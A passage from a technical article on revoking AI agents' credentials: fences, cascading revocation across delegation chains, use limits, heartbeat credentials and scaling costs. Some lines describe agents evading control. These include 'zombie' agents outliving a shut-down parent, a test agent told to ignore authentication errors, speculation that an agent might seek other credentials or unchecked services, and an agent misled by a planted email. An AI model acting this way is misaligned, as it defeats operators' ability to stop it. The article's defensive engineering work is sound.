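| 10:27 | The carrier and the payment company put up fences | Both refuse anything new under the old grant |
| 10:30 | The planning agent tries to confirm the booking | The carrier refuses |

Each provider can tell from its own log whether an action came before or after its own fence, so it doesn't have to compare its clock with the issuer's. Once the fence is up, the payment company signs a receipt showing that it accepted the deposit before the fence. Zhu and Wang's method accounts for the deposit but doesn't reverse it. The law can have a similar effect, since an outsider who had no notice of the revocation may still be able to hold the furniture maker to what its agent agreed to.

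Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, proposes a similar rule for single actions. A system must record the revocation and the start of the action so that it's clear which came first. If the action started first, the revocation counts as late and can't be used to claim that the action never happened. If the system can't tell, it must refuse the action or report the outcome as uncertain rather than guess from the clocks. Schrock also defines a signed revocation statement that anyone with the right public key can check offline, but notes that the statement can't prove that every verifier has seen it.

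Messages in transit have to be tracked separately, because both sides can correctly report that nothing is pending while an order is on its way. For example, the marketplace may report that it has nothing waiting to go out and then send the carrier an order, which arrives just after the carrier reports that nothing has come in. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique number and match every message sent before the cut with exactly one outcome at the other end: accepted, refused at the fence or expired.

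### Three verdicts and seventeen tests

A separate checker reviews the providers' reports and gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every provider on the list has put up its fence and accounted for all work and messages under the old grant. "Not quiescent" means the checker has found something specific that is still active, such as an unfinished job. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. If the marketplace doesn't answer, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the furniture maker waits. But if the checker also knows of an active job at the carrier, the verdict is "not quiescent", because a known problem overrides a missing report.

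The two researchers tested this with 17 cases on a single computer. In the main comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it.

| What the controller did | Cases | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Cancelled and made the cut, but put up no fence | 1 | Yes |
| Cancelled, made the cut and put up the fence | 2 | No |
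| The same, then restarted the system | 1 | No |
| The same, with a second process that had loaded the old records | 1 | No |

In every case the worker confirmed the cancellation before it submitted the action, so a controller that relied on the confirmation would have treated the task as over. The cut alone did not stop the action, but the fence did.

The other ten cases covered situations such as missing evidence, messages in transit, shared work with a second source of authority, and attempts to reuse a certificate. All 17 cases came out as expected. A second program, which shared no code with the first, gave the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified. These results suggest that the software follows its own rules. But the same two people designed the method, the cases and the checker, and they simulated the providers on one machine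 without using any outside service.

Zhu and Wang also prove that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong, provided that nine assumptions hold. They use two more to show that the process eventually finishes. Several of the nine would be hard to meet in practice:

- Somebody has listed every service, queue and tool that work under the grant can reach.
- Each provider can put up a fence that takes effect at a definite point in its log, and can list everything it accepted before then.
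- Every piece of work carries a record of whose authority it depends on.
- Every message between providers has its own number, and providers don't falsify their records.

The furniture maker can list its marketplace, carrier and payment company, but it may not know the carrier's subcontractors. A commercial service also has little reason to build a fence for one customer's agent, much as browser makers and certificate authorities once waited for each other to act on revocation. If a service issues no final receipt and offers no way to query its work, block it or see it expire, the furniture maker can't get a "quiescent" verdict.

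## Agents that create agents: revoking a whole chain of credentials

A gateway that receives a revocation notice for the purchasing agent can refuse that agent's calls but still accept calls from its helpers, because the notice names only the parent agent. Suppose the purchasing agent starts two helpers at 10:10, one to compare timber prices and one to book deliveries, and gives each its own credential. An engineer revokes the purchasing agent's token at 10:25. The delivery helper may still be able to book a lorry at 10:26, depending on where its credential came from and what the freight carrier checks.

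### Children with tokens of their own

In OAuth, an agent can get a credential for a helper through token exchange, by sending its own token to the issuer and receiving a new one, usually with narrower permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the IETF standard, treats this as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. It leaves each implementation to decide whether revoking the first token also revokes the second. The issuer may also give the helper a refresh token when the helper needs to keep working after the original token stops being valid.

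So the delivery helper's token can keep working after its parent's token is revoked or even expires. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses expiry with a rule that no child's permission may last longer than its parent's. If the purchasing agent's token expires at 11:00, the helper's must expire by then. Even so, the helper's token could still work for up to 35 minutes after the revocation at 10:25.

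An issuer can close this gap by recording which credentials belong together. According to Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens*, the login company Auth0 issues tokens under a grant, which records that an application may use something on a user's behalf. Revoking the grant revokes all its tokens. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity system that records each agent's parent. When an operator deletes an agent, the system finds and revokes every descendant, along with its API keys. The revoked agents can't restore the branch by issuing new credentials, and restoring it requires a separately verified starting point, such as another person.

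*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a standard request for this kind of cascade. The engineer gives the agent's identifier instead of a token, along with a depth, which is 0 for that agent alone and −1 for all its descendants. The engineer can also suspend the agents for a set number of seconds or remove only some permissions. The issuer replies with a list of the affected agents and any failures. In the paper's example, one request revokes an agent, its three children and 15 tokens.

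This suits agents better than the standard OAuth revocation request, which would require the engineer to have a copy of every token. But Chen and Su don't explain how the issuer learns which agent created which. Their request also goes to a single issuer, so it would miss a helper whose token came from the carrier's own issuer. The draft's security section is still blank, although a thief who could send such a request might shut down all of a company's agents at once. Chen and Su, who work at China Mobile, submitted the draft as individuals in April 2026, and it was due to expire on 29 October.

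### Copies that the issuer never sees

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let an agent make a token for a helper without contacting the issuer. They use a chain of HMACs, which are short fingerprints of messages that only someone with the secret key can compute.

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k,\ \mathit{id}) \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1},\ c_i)$$

Here $k$ is the issuer's secret key, $\mathit{id}$ is the token's identifier, and each $c_i$ is a restriction. The purchasing agent holds $s_0$. To make the delivery helper's token, it adds the restriction "delivery bookings only", computes $s_1$ and gives the helper only $s_1$. The helper can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the first one without $s_0$. To check a token, the carrier repeats the calculation from $k$ and compares the results. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that the carrier could also forge tokens,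 because it needs $k$ for this check.

Biscuits, a newer format, use public-key signatures instead. Each agent in the chain appends a signed block that narrows the permissions, and a verifier needs only public keys to check the signatures. In Prakash's identity protocol for agents, which builds on Biscuits, each additional agent adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. A verifier can check a chain of five delegations in less than a millisecond.

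South called revoking such copies largely unsolved, but one part of the problem has a good answer. A helper's Biscuit still contains the blocks that came before its own, and each block has a unique revocation identifier, according to the library documentation on docs.rs. If the carrier's list of revoked identifiers includes the one for the block issued to the purchasing agent, the carrier can refuse that agent's token and every copy made from it, including copies the issuer never saw. Macaroons allow the same, because every copy keeps the original identifier.

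The carrier still has to learn which identifiers the furniture maker has revoked, through a list, a query or a notice, with the usual delays. Stopping only the delivery helper is harder because the furniture maker's server has never received the helper's block. The purchasing agent or one of the verifiers has to report the block's identifier first.

Prakash prefers tokens that expire in under an hour and makes a revocation list optional. In a test, the software rejected all 600 attacks, including attempts to widen permissions and to reuse expired tokens, but none of the six kinds of attack involved a copy of a revoked token.

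*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that rewrite their own code, start several new versions of themselves and sometimes restore an old one. A version that was offline during a revocation might later present a permission it had stored beforehand. Restoring an old version could also restore a permission that its owner has since revoked.

Zhu and Wang keep a permanent record outside the agents' control. Each version of an agent gets a new number, even if its code is identical to an earlier one, and a gateway checks before every important action whether any of the version's ancestors has lost its authority. This catches offline descendants when they attempt an important action. But every such action then depends on the central record, and the main reason to copy tokens offline is to avoid that dependence.

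### Agents with two parents

Revoking everything below an agent can stop work that should continue. In the earlier booking example, the carrier's planning agent worked for both the furniture maker and a flooring company. Suppose it also has a helper agent that plans routes. If the furniture maker withdraws the authority it granted and the carrier revokes the whole branch, both agents stop, and the flooring company gets no deliveries.

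Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking one delegation, the link between a parent and a child, instead of the child itself. They assume that an agent may work as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the furniture maker. If $G$ is the whole network and somebody withdraws the delegation $e$, the agents that must stop are

$$T(e) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

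where $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents with at least one such chain. In other words, an agent stops only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation.

| Withdrawn delegation to the planning agent | Agents that should stop | Agents that stop if the carrier revokes the whole branch |
|---|---|---|
| From the furniture maker | None | Planning agent and route helper |
| From the flooring company | None | Planning agent and route helper |
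| From both | Planning agent and route helper | Planning agent and route helper |

Software can easily get the last row wrong by handling the two withdrawals separately. Neither withdrawal stops an agent on its own, so combining the two results leaves both agents running. The software has to remove both delegations before it looks for unbroken chains. In tests on random networks, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 cases.

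The researchers also ran 25 variants of workflows built with LangGraph, an agent framework, 20 times each. In 13 variants, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then replayed 320 withdrawals in which the agent had another parent. VERA kept the agent working every time, while revoking the whole branch wrongly stopped it every time. In all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have stopped an agent at another organisation, a cascade that followed only one organisation's records left at least one such agent running.

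These perfect scores follow from the definitions, so they show that the software works but not how often companies would need it. The researchers also examined the code of 28 published applications and found that 31 of 47 workflow graphs had a step with more than one predecessor. That suggests sharing is common, although a step in a workflow isn't always an agent with its own permissions.

VERA lets a verifier check the result without contacting a central service. Each organisation signs the delegations it makes and a list of those its agents have accepted. Checking the proof for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a verifier has to do this only when a revocation arrives. But VERA leaves delivery of the revocation to other systems. Its rule also doesn't fit an agent that needs permission from all its parents. If somebody steals the planning agent's key, the carrier should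 revoke the agent itself, however many parents it has.

### Limiting the number of uses

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at Okta, simulated the limit on uses that South suggests, along with three other methods. Each simulation ran in ticks, which can stand for any fixed interval. In one scenario, a single agent made 100 calls per tick. In another, ten much slower agents formed a chain of delegations three levels deep.

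| Method | Calls after revocation, one fast agent | Calls after revocation, chain of ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice | 500 | 14.9 |
| Time limit | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Regular check with the issuer | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Limit on uses | 50 | 32.3 |

In the first column, the fast agent made 6,000 calls under the time limit (100 calls per tick for 60 ticks) and 50 calls under the 50-use limit. The use limit would have held it to 50 calls even at ten times the speed, but it also required the agent to contact the issuer once every 50 calls, or for 2% of its calls. A limit of ten uses would raise that to 10%.

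If an agent's speed is known, a time limit can replace a limit on uses. For example, a credential that lasts half a tick limits an agent making 100 calls per tick to 50 calls. A limit on uses helps when the speed is unpredictable, but it also needs an expiry date, because a slow agent could otherwise save its last few uses for weeks.

In the chain of ten agents, the limit on uses did slightly worse than the time limit. The comparison favoured the time limit, because the agents were slow and their credentials had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came. A more general problem is that the limit on uses applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 60 uses each can make up to 600 calls between them.

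An agent that can create helpers could multiply its allowance if each helper receives a full copy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that may each buy one item for a task that needs only one, so together they buy two without either exceeding its limit. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the total before it buys anything. Zhu and Wang make a parent divide its remaining budget among its children. Prakash's tokens carry a spending limit, but verifiers don't add up what each agent has spent, so the software that runs the agents has to do it.

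Parakhin also notes that a limit on uses doesn't limit the harm of each use. An attacker with 50 calls left would choose the most damaging ones, and a single bank transfer could harm the furniture maker more than 49 price queries.

### Heartbeats from the parent

All these methods require a message about the revocation or regular contact with the issuer. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a design in which a parent agent's silence is enough to revoke its children's credentials. Deochake, who works at SentinelOne, wants to stop "zombie agents", which keep working after an operator has shut down their parent.

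1. The parent creates a key for each child and a credential that ties the child to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends this heartbeat to its children.
3. When a child calls the freight carrier, the carrier sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with the latest heartbeat it has.
4. The carrier checks both signatures and the tie between child and parent. It also checks against its own clock that the heartbeat is at most three intervals old. It does all this offline, with a copy of the parent's public key that it stored earlier.

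To revoke the whole family, the operator stops the parent. Let $\Delta$ be the interval between heartbeats and $A$ the maximum age that the carrier accepts. Interval number $e$ begins at time $e\Delta$. If the parent stops during that interval, its last heartbeat carries the number $e$, and the carrier accepts it as long as

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{\Delta} \right\rfloor - e \le \frac{A}{\Delta}$$

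This holds until $t = e\Delta + A + \Delta$. The parent can't have stopped before $e\Delta$, so the children have at most $A + \Delta$ left. A carrier whose clock is slow by $\varepsilon$ accepts the heartbeat for that much longer:

$$W \le A + \Delta + \varepsilon$$

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and a heartbeat every ten, the children can keep access for at most 40 seconds after the parent stops, not counting clock error. If the last heartbeat went out at 10:25:00 and the operator stopped the parent at 10:25:01, the carrier would refuse the children from 10:25:40, 39 seconds later. If the operator had stopped the parent at 10:25:09, the children would have kept access for 31 seconds.

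Clock errors can also disrupt healthy agents. A carrier with a fast clock refuses heartbeats too early. One with a slow clock may refuse the newest heartbeat because its timestamp appears to be in the future, as Deochake's software did in a test.

### What the tests measured

| Test | Calculated limit | Longest time measured |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 8 s | 7.8 s |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 s | 39.2 s |
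| Three levels of agents | 8 s | 8.16 s |
| 49 agents on four levels | 20 s | 16.0 s |
| Five workers using a language model | 20 s | 11.9 s |

The largest tree had one root agent, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the root, verifiers refused all 48 other agents within the limit. The test with three levels exceeded its limit by 0.16 seconds, although Deochake counts it as passed. A small timing delay could explain this, but a limit that Deochake calls deterministic should allow for such delays.

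In the test with five workers, the agents made 48 calls after their parent stopped and then none. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. In another test, Deochake told an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep calling its tools. The agent made ten calls, and the verifier refused them all.

Deochake ran the tests on a single Apple M2 workstation, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and partly simulating network delays. The time limit depends on the verifier's clock, so a more capable agent shouldn't be able to extend it. Such an agent might instead look for other credentials or for a service that doesn't check heartbeats.

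In a tree of agents, the verifier has to check a heartbeat from every ancestor. The procedure that Deochake sets out in detail checks only the direct parent's, so a coordinator could keep signing heartbeats after the root's had stopped, and its workers would keep their access even after the coordinator had lost its own. Deochake's estimate that overhead grows with the number of levels implies that every ancestor is checked, and the three lower levels of the 49-agent tree did stop at almost the same time. If each agent instead stopped signing only after losing its own access, the delays would add up, and the workers could keep their access for 80 seconds.

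### Where the factor of 90 comes from

Deochake reports that heartbeats give a window 90 times shorter than OAuth does (40 seconds instead of 3,600), but the OAuth figure assumes a one-hour token that no verifier checks with the issuer. Compared with the five-minute certificates in the same comparison, the window is 7.5 times shorter. Compared with a 40-second token, it would be the same length, because a stolen or unwanted token would expire just as quickly.

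Heartbeats move the work from the issuer to the parent. If 1,000 helpers had 40-second tokens and renewed them every ten seconds, they could survive a 30-second interruption, as they can with heartbeats, but the issuer would have to answer 100 requests a second. With hourly tokens renewed halfway through, it would answer about one every two seconds. With heartbeats, the issuer does nothing. The parent signs one message every ten seconds, however many helpers it has, and sends each a 168-byte copy, or about 17 KB a second in all.

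Besides this saving, heartbeats help when a verifier loses its connection to the issuer. The verifier can no longer learn of revocations, but it can still see that a heartbeat is too old. The advantage is much smaller while the connection works. In the earlier token theft, the marketplace checked every call with the issuer and refused the token a minute after the engineer's decision.

Deochake would let the OAuth token last 24 hours, since the heartbeat limits its use. This creates the same danger as Microsoft's 28-hour tokens. If a payment company checks the signature and expiry date but ignores the heartbeat fields, it will accept the children's tokens for up to a day after their parent has stopped.

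### When heartbeats get lost

A child agent that misses too many heartbeats loses its access, even if nobody meant to revoke it. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals. When the network lost 10% of messages at random, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Deochake explains that a child loses access only after missing four heartbeats in a row, which has a probability of $0.1^4$, or 0.01%.

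The start of each run probably accounts for most of the difference. A child that misses its very first heartbeat has no older one to show. If $p$ is the share of messages lost and each child makes one attempt per interval, the expected share of wrongful refusals over 100 intervals is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + 97p^4}{100}$$

This gives 0.12% at 10% loss and 1.20% at 30% loss, close to the 0.15% and 1.24% that Deochake reports. An average over 100 intervals therefore understates the problem for companies that start a new agent for every task. At 10% loss, one new agent in ten could not work for its first ten seconds. The parent could avoid this by giving the new agent a current heartbeat with its credential.

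Real networks also tend to lose messages in bursts. If the connection between the purchasing agent and its helpers fails for 40 seconds, all the helpers stop. The same happens if the purchasing agent crashes and takes a minute to restart. Deochake concedes that this would be unacceptable for critical work and suggests sending heartbeats by two routes or preparing some in advance. A reserve of three heartbeats cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%, but it also lets a child keep working for up to 70 seconds after its parent stops, instead of 40. An operator could stop the child sooner by replacing the parent's key at every verifier, but that requires the network connection that heartbeats are supposed to make unnecessary.

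### When the parent is the problem

Heartbeats show only that the parent is still signing. If a planted email misleads the purchasing agent, it keeps signing, and its helpers keep following its bad instructions. Someone has to notice and stop it, which took 20 minutes in the earlier theft. Waiting for the heartbeats to lapse would have added at most 40 seconds.

To stop one child but not the others, Deochake would have the parent no longer send that child heartbeats. All the children get the same heartbeat, though, so the excluded child could copy a fresh one from a sibling. A separate heartbeat for each child would prevent this, but a parent with 1,000 children would then have to sign 1,000 heartbeats every ten seconds instead of one.

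In the worst case, a thief has the parent's heartbeat key and can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the real parent is stopped. Deochake acknowledges that no offline check can help and that every verifier must be told over the network to drop the key. The proposed safeguard is to keep the key in secure hardware so that nobody can copy it. An attacker who controls the parent's software may still be able to get signatures from the hardware, but the operator can end this by shutting down the machine. If the operator has lost control of the machine too, a notice must be pushed to the verifiers, and every gateway has to act on it.

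## What ten million agents a day would cost each design

The furniture maker's few agents would put little strain on any of these designs, but a company that hosts agents for thousands of such firms would have far more credentials to issue, check and revoke. This section compares how each design would handle the same workload from one such host.

### The assumptions

The host starts 10 million agent runs a day, evenly over 24 hours. Each run lasts 20 minutes and makes ten tool calls a minute, for a total of 200. Every run gets its own credential, and the host revokes 1% of them early. That is about the share of website certificates that Mozilla found revoked in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a revocation rate for agents. The calls pass through 1,000 gateways, and any agent may use any of them.

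The host therefore starts 116 agents a second, and the number running at once is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{20}{1{,}440} \approx 139{,}000$$

Together they make about 23,000 calls a second. The host revokes 100,000 credentials a day, or a little more than one a second.

### Lifetimes and lists

Let $N$ be the number of runs a day, $D$ the length of a run, $L$ the lifetime of a credential and $\rho$ the share that the host revokes. An agent that outlives its credential needs another, so the host issues

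$$\frac{N}{86{,}400}\left\lceil\frac{D}{L}\right\rceil$$

credentials a second. A revocation list holds each entry until the credential expires. At 40 bytes an entry, close to the average that Liu and colleagues measured for website certificates, its size in bytes is at most $40\rho NL$, with $L$ in days. A status list needs one bit for every unexpired credential, whether or not the host has revoked it.

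| Credential lifetime | Issued per second | Revocation list | Status list, uncompressed | Status list, compressed | Calls a thief can make before expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 116 | 1.5 GB | 456 MB | about 50 MB | 5.3 million |
| One day | 116 | 4 MB | 1.25 MB | 135 KB | 14,400 |
| One hour | 116 | 170 KB | 52 KB | about 6 KB | 600 |
| Five minutes | 463 | 14 KB | 17 KB | under 1 KB | 50 |

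The compressed sizes are based on the comparison by Looker and colleagues, who found that a list of 10 million credentials with 1% revoked compresses to 135 KB. The last column assumes that the thief copies a new credential and works at the same pace as the agent.

Cutting the lifetime from a year to an hour makes both lists 8,760 times shorter and adds no work for the issuer, because a 20-minute agent needs one credential either way. The issuer's work increases when credentials expire before the run ends. Looker and colleagues warn that frequent reissuing burdens the issuer, and here five-minute credentials quadruple its work. If agents renew halfway through each credential's lifetime, as SPIRE does, each run needs eight credentials, and the issuer must create 926 a second.

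The one-hour credential also lasts 40 minutes longer than the agent. Someone who copies it as the run ends can make 400 calls. The host could revoke every credential when its agent finishes, but the revocation list would hold about 280,000 entries and take up 11 MB. A lifetime just over 20 minutes would remove most of those 40 minutes without adding any entries.

### Checks, notices and heartbeats

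The remaining designs create work for as long as agents are running. For comparison, the table includes gateways that download a list of the one-hour credentials every minute.

| Design | Average load per second | What makes the load grow | Calls possible after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status query on every call | 23,000 queries | Calls | None |
| Pushed notice to every gateway | 1,160 notices | Revocations and gateways | Few, if every gateway acts on it |
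| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 13,900 messages, 2.3 MB | Running agents | About 7 |
| Revocation list every minute | 17 downloads, 2.8 MB | Gateways, revocations and lifetime | About 10 |
| Compressed status list every minute | 17 downloads, 0.1 MB | Gateways, credentials and lifetime | About 10 |

The last two rows assume that the host publishes a new list as soon as it revokes a credential. With year-long credentials, the same downloads of the full revocation list would take 24 GB, or about 195 gigabits, a second. That is almost five times the traffic Cloudflare attributed to GlobalSign's list after Heartbleed. The host could send only the changes, about 3 KB a minute, but a gateway that starts up or loses its copy would still need the whole 1.5 GB list.

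Storing the answers to status queries reduces the load much only if an agent keeps using the same gateway. If it does, and the gateway keeps each answer for a minute, the load falls from 23,000 queries a second to 2,300. If the agent's calls go to gateways at random, the gateway usually has no stored answer for that agent, and storing answers saves less than 1%. Each query also makes the agent wait. Deochake simulated networks with a round trip of 50 milliseconds between regions and 150 between continents. With those delays, 200 queries would add 10 seconds to a 20-minute run between regions, or 30 seconds between continents.

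Heartbeats require no query, but the gateway has to check them on every call. Deochake measured 0.156 milliseconds for the full check on an Apple M2 computer, so 23,000 calls a second would take 3.6 seconds of processor time each second, or less than half a percent of one processor at each of 1,000 gateways. Deochake expects distributing the heartbeats to become the bottleneck beyond about 10,000 agents and suggests relaying them through intermediate servers.

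The load from notices is low, at 1,160 a second, only because the host revokes few credentials. If the host also asks each gateway to confirm that it has started refusing the credential, as Liu, Yu and Zhang recommend, the number of messages doubles.

Expiry and lists work well together because expiry keeps the list short and the list stops credentials that haven't expired. With one-hour credentials and a status list downloaded every minute, a thief can make about ten calls after a revocation, compared with up to 600 with expiry alone, and the host has to serve a 6 KB file 17 times a second. Checking every call would prevent those ten calls but require 23,000 queries a second. The host could reserve that check for calls that could do serious damage. If one call in 100 moves money, checking only those takes about 230 queries a second.

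Expiry can't stop an agent that misbehaves while using its own credential, because the agent finishes after 20 minutes and the credential lasts an hour. If the host notices the problem halfway through and can't stop the process, the agent has 100 calls left, and only a revocation list, a status query, a revocation notice or a heartbeat can prevent them.

### Two changed assumptions

The run length and the share of revoked credentials could both easily be wrong. One alternative is that runs last 45 seconds instead of 20 minutes, with the same number of runs at the same pace. Another is that runs still last 20 minutes but the host revokes 10% of their credentials.

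| | Original assumptions | 45-second runs | 10% revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 139,000 | 5,200 | 139,000 |
| One-hour credentials issued per second | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Five-minute credentials issued per second | 463 | 116 | 463 |
| Revocation list, one-hour credentials | 170 KB | 170 KB | 1.7 MB |
| Uncompressed status list, one-hour credentials | 52 KB | 52 KB | 52 KB |
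| Status queries per second | 23,000 | 870 | 23,000 |
| Pushed notices per second | 1,160 | 1,160 | 11,600 |
| Heartbeat traffic per second | 2.3 MB | 88 KB | 2.3 MB |

Short lifetimes are still beneficial after both changes. The benefit is greater in the second column, because a five-minute credential outlasts a 45-second agent and puts no more load on the issuer than an hourly one.

With 45-second runs, the ranking of queries and notices reverses, and checking every call takes fewer messages than notifying every gateway. Each call requires one query, while each revocation requires one notice per gateway. With $G$ gateways, notices average $\rho G$ messages per run, which is ten under the original assumptions, so queries use more messages only for agents that make more than ten calls. With 10% revoked, that threshold rises to 100 calls, still below the 200 that a 20-minute agent makes. The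 host could lower the threshold by sending each notice only to the gateways the agent can use.

Notices would perform far worse in a mass revocation than either column indicates. If the host discovered a flaw in the software of all 139,000 running agents and sent every gateway a separate notice about each one, it would have to send 139 million notices. At the usual rate that would take 33 hours, and every one-hour credential would have expired long before then. The cutoff method that AWS uses would need only one message to each gateway.

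### Let's Encrypt's loads

Issuing 10 million credentials a day is not an extraordinary load. Let's Encrypt first issued more than 10 million certificates in one day at the end of September 2025 and often did so by the end of that year, according to ISRG (2025). The five-minute credentials would require issuing 40 million a day. ISRG (2024) thought Let's Encrypt might conceivably have to issue 100 million a day within the next decade.

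Public certificates take more work to issue than an agent's token, because the authority has to check control of the domain and log the result. But Let's Encrypt's growing volume also strained parts of its system that a token issuer would need. Its gigabit network became too slow to keep copies of its database synchronized, and it now uses 25-gigabit connections. A host that wants to revoke credentials individually also has to keep a record of each one.

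Peak load can also be much higher than the average, because agents need credentials when they start, and many may start together. InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026) describes how Modal, a cloud company, rebuilt its system to create tens of thousands of sandboxes a second. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run code. If 10,000 new sandboxes a second each needed a credential, the issuer would face 86 times the average load in this calculation.

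For online checks, the best comparison is Let's Encrypt's discontinued OCSP service. Aas put its peak in early 2025 at more than 140,000 requests a second, but a later letter by Aas, *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025), gives 50,000 a second for the start of that year. The higher figure is probably closer, because Let's Encrypt had earlier given Helme weekly totals of 83 billion requests overall and 11 billion that reached its own servers, or about 137,000 and 18,000 a second (*Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*). Ristić's figure of 12 billion requests a day comes from the same exchange, so it isn't independent support.

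The host's 23,000 queries a second are more than the 15,000 to 18,000 OCSP requests a second that reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. By the higher figure, Let's Encrypt handled six times as many requests as the host in total, but stored copies answered 87% of them. A query on every call is meant to get a new answer each time, so the requests that reached Let's Encrypt's own servers are the fairer comparison.

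Faster agents would cause many more queries. In Deochake's test with ordinary OAuth tokens, the five agents made about 47 calls a minute each. At that pace, 139,000 agents would cause about 109,000 queries a second, and a thief could make 2,820 calls in an hour, 235 in five minutes or 31 in 40 seconds. The lists and heartbeats would stay the same size.

### How many agents there are, and how long they run

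Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management system, between May and mid-November. This figure doesn't show how many runs there are each day, because a registered agent may start many times a day or never. If the average agent ran once every five days, there would be 10 million runs a day.

Microsoft is also giving agents built on other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce's and Amazon's, identities that customers can manage and revoke. These identities can last for months, so they suit a status list better than the credentials for single runs do. A status list covering 50 million identities, with 1% revoked, would compress to under 700 KB. A host could use the list to refuse renewals to a revoked agent and let the credentials for its runs expire.

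Weld and Adams, in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, report that Modal runs millions of sandboxes a day and supports up to 50,000 at once for each customer, so the assumption of 10 million runs a day looks reasonable for one large host. But some customers use sandboxes to train models by trial and error, and many of those sandboxes probably never contact an outside service or need a credential for one. The growth in demand also comes from training, since Weld and Adams write that it can require millions of sandboxes at once. A million agents running at once at the assumed pace would make 167,000 calls a second. Checking each call would produce more traffic than Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled at its peak.

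Data on how long agents run are worse. Modal's account of a promotional weekend at Lovable, a service for building apps with AI, gives a rough upper limit. Modal ran over a million sandboxes in 48 hours, with at most 20,000 at once. Dividing that peak by the average of about 21,000 starts an hour gives an average sandbox lifetime of at most 58 minutes. The true average could be much lower, and a sandbox may stay open after its agent has finished.

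Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better timings, which come from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. So 20 minutes is a long run by that measure, and the 45-second column may describe most runs better. But a credential may stay in use for longer than one turn, because a session can contain many turns, with the agent waiting for a person in between, and may keep the same credential throughout.

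The missing figure is churn, meaning how many agents start each day with their own credential and how soon they finish. Even the companies that run the models can't easily supply it. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group the requests that customers' programs send to its models into agent sessions. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If agents ran one after another for all of that time, 20 hours could mean 60 runs of 20 minutes or 1,600 runs of 45 seconds. If every run needed a new credential, the issuer would have to create almost 27 times as many in the second case.
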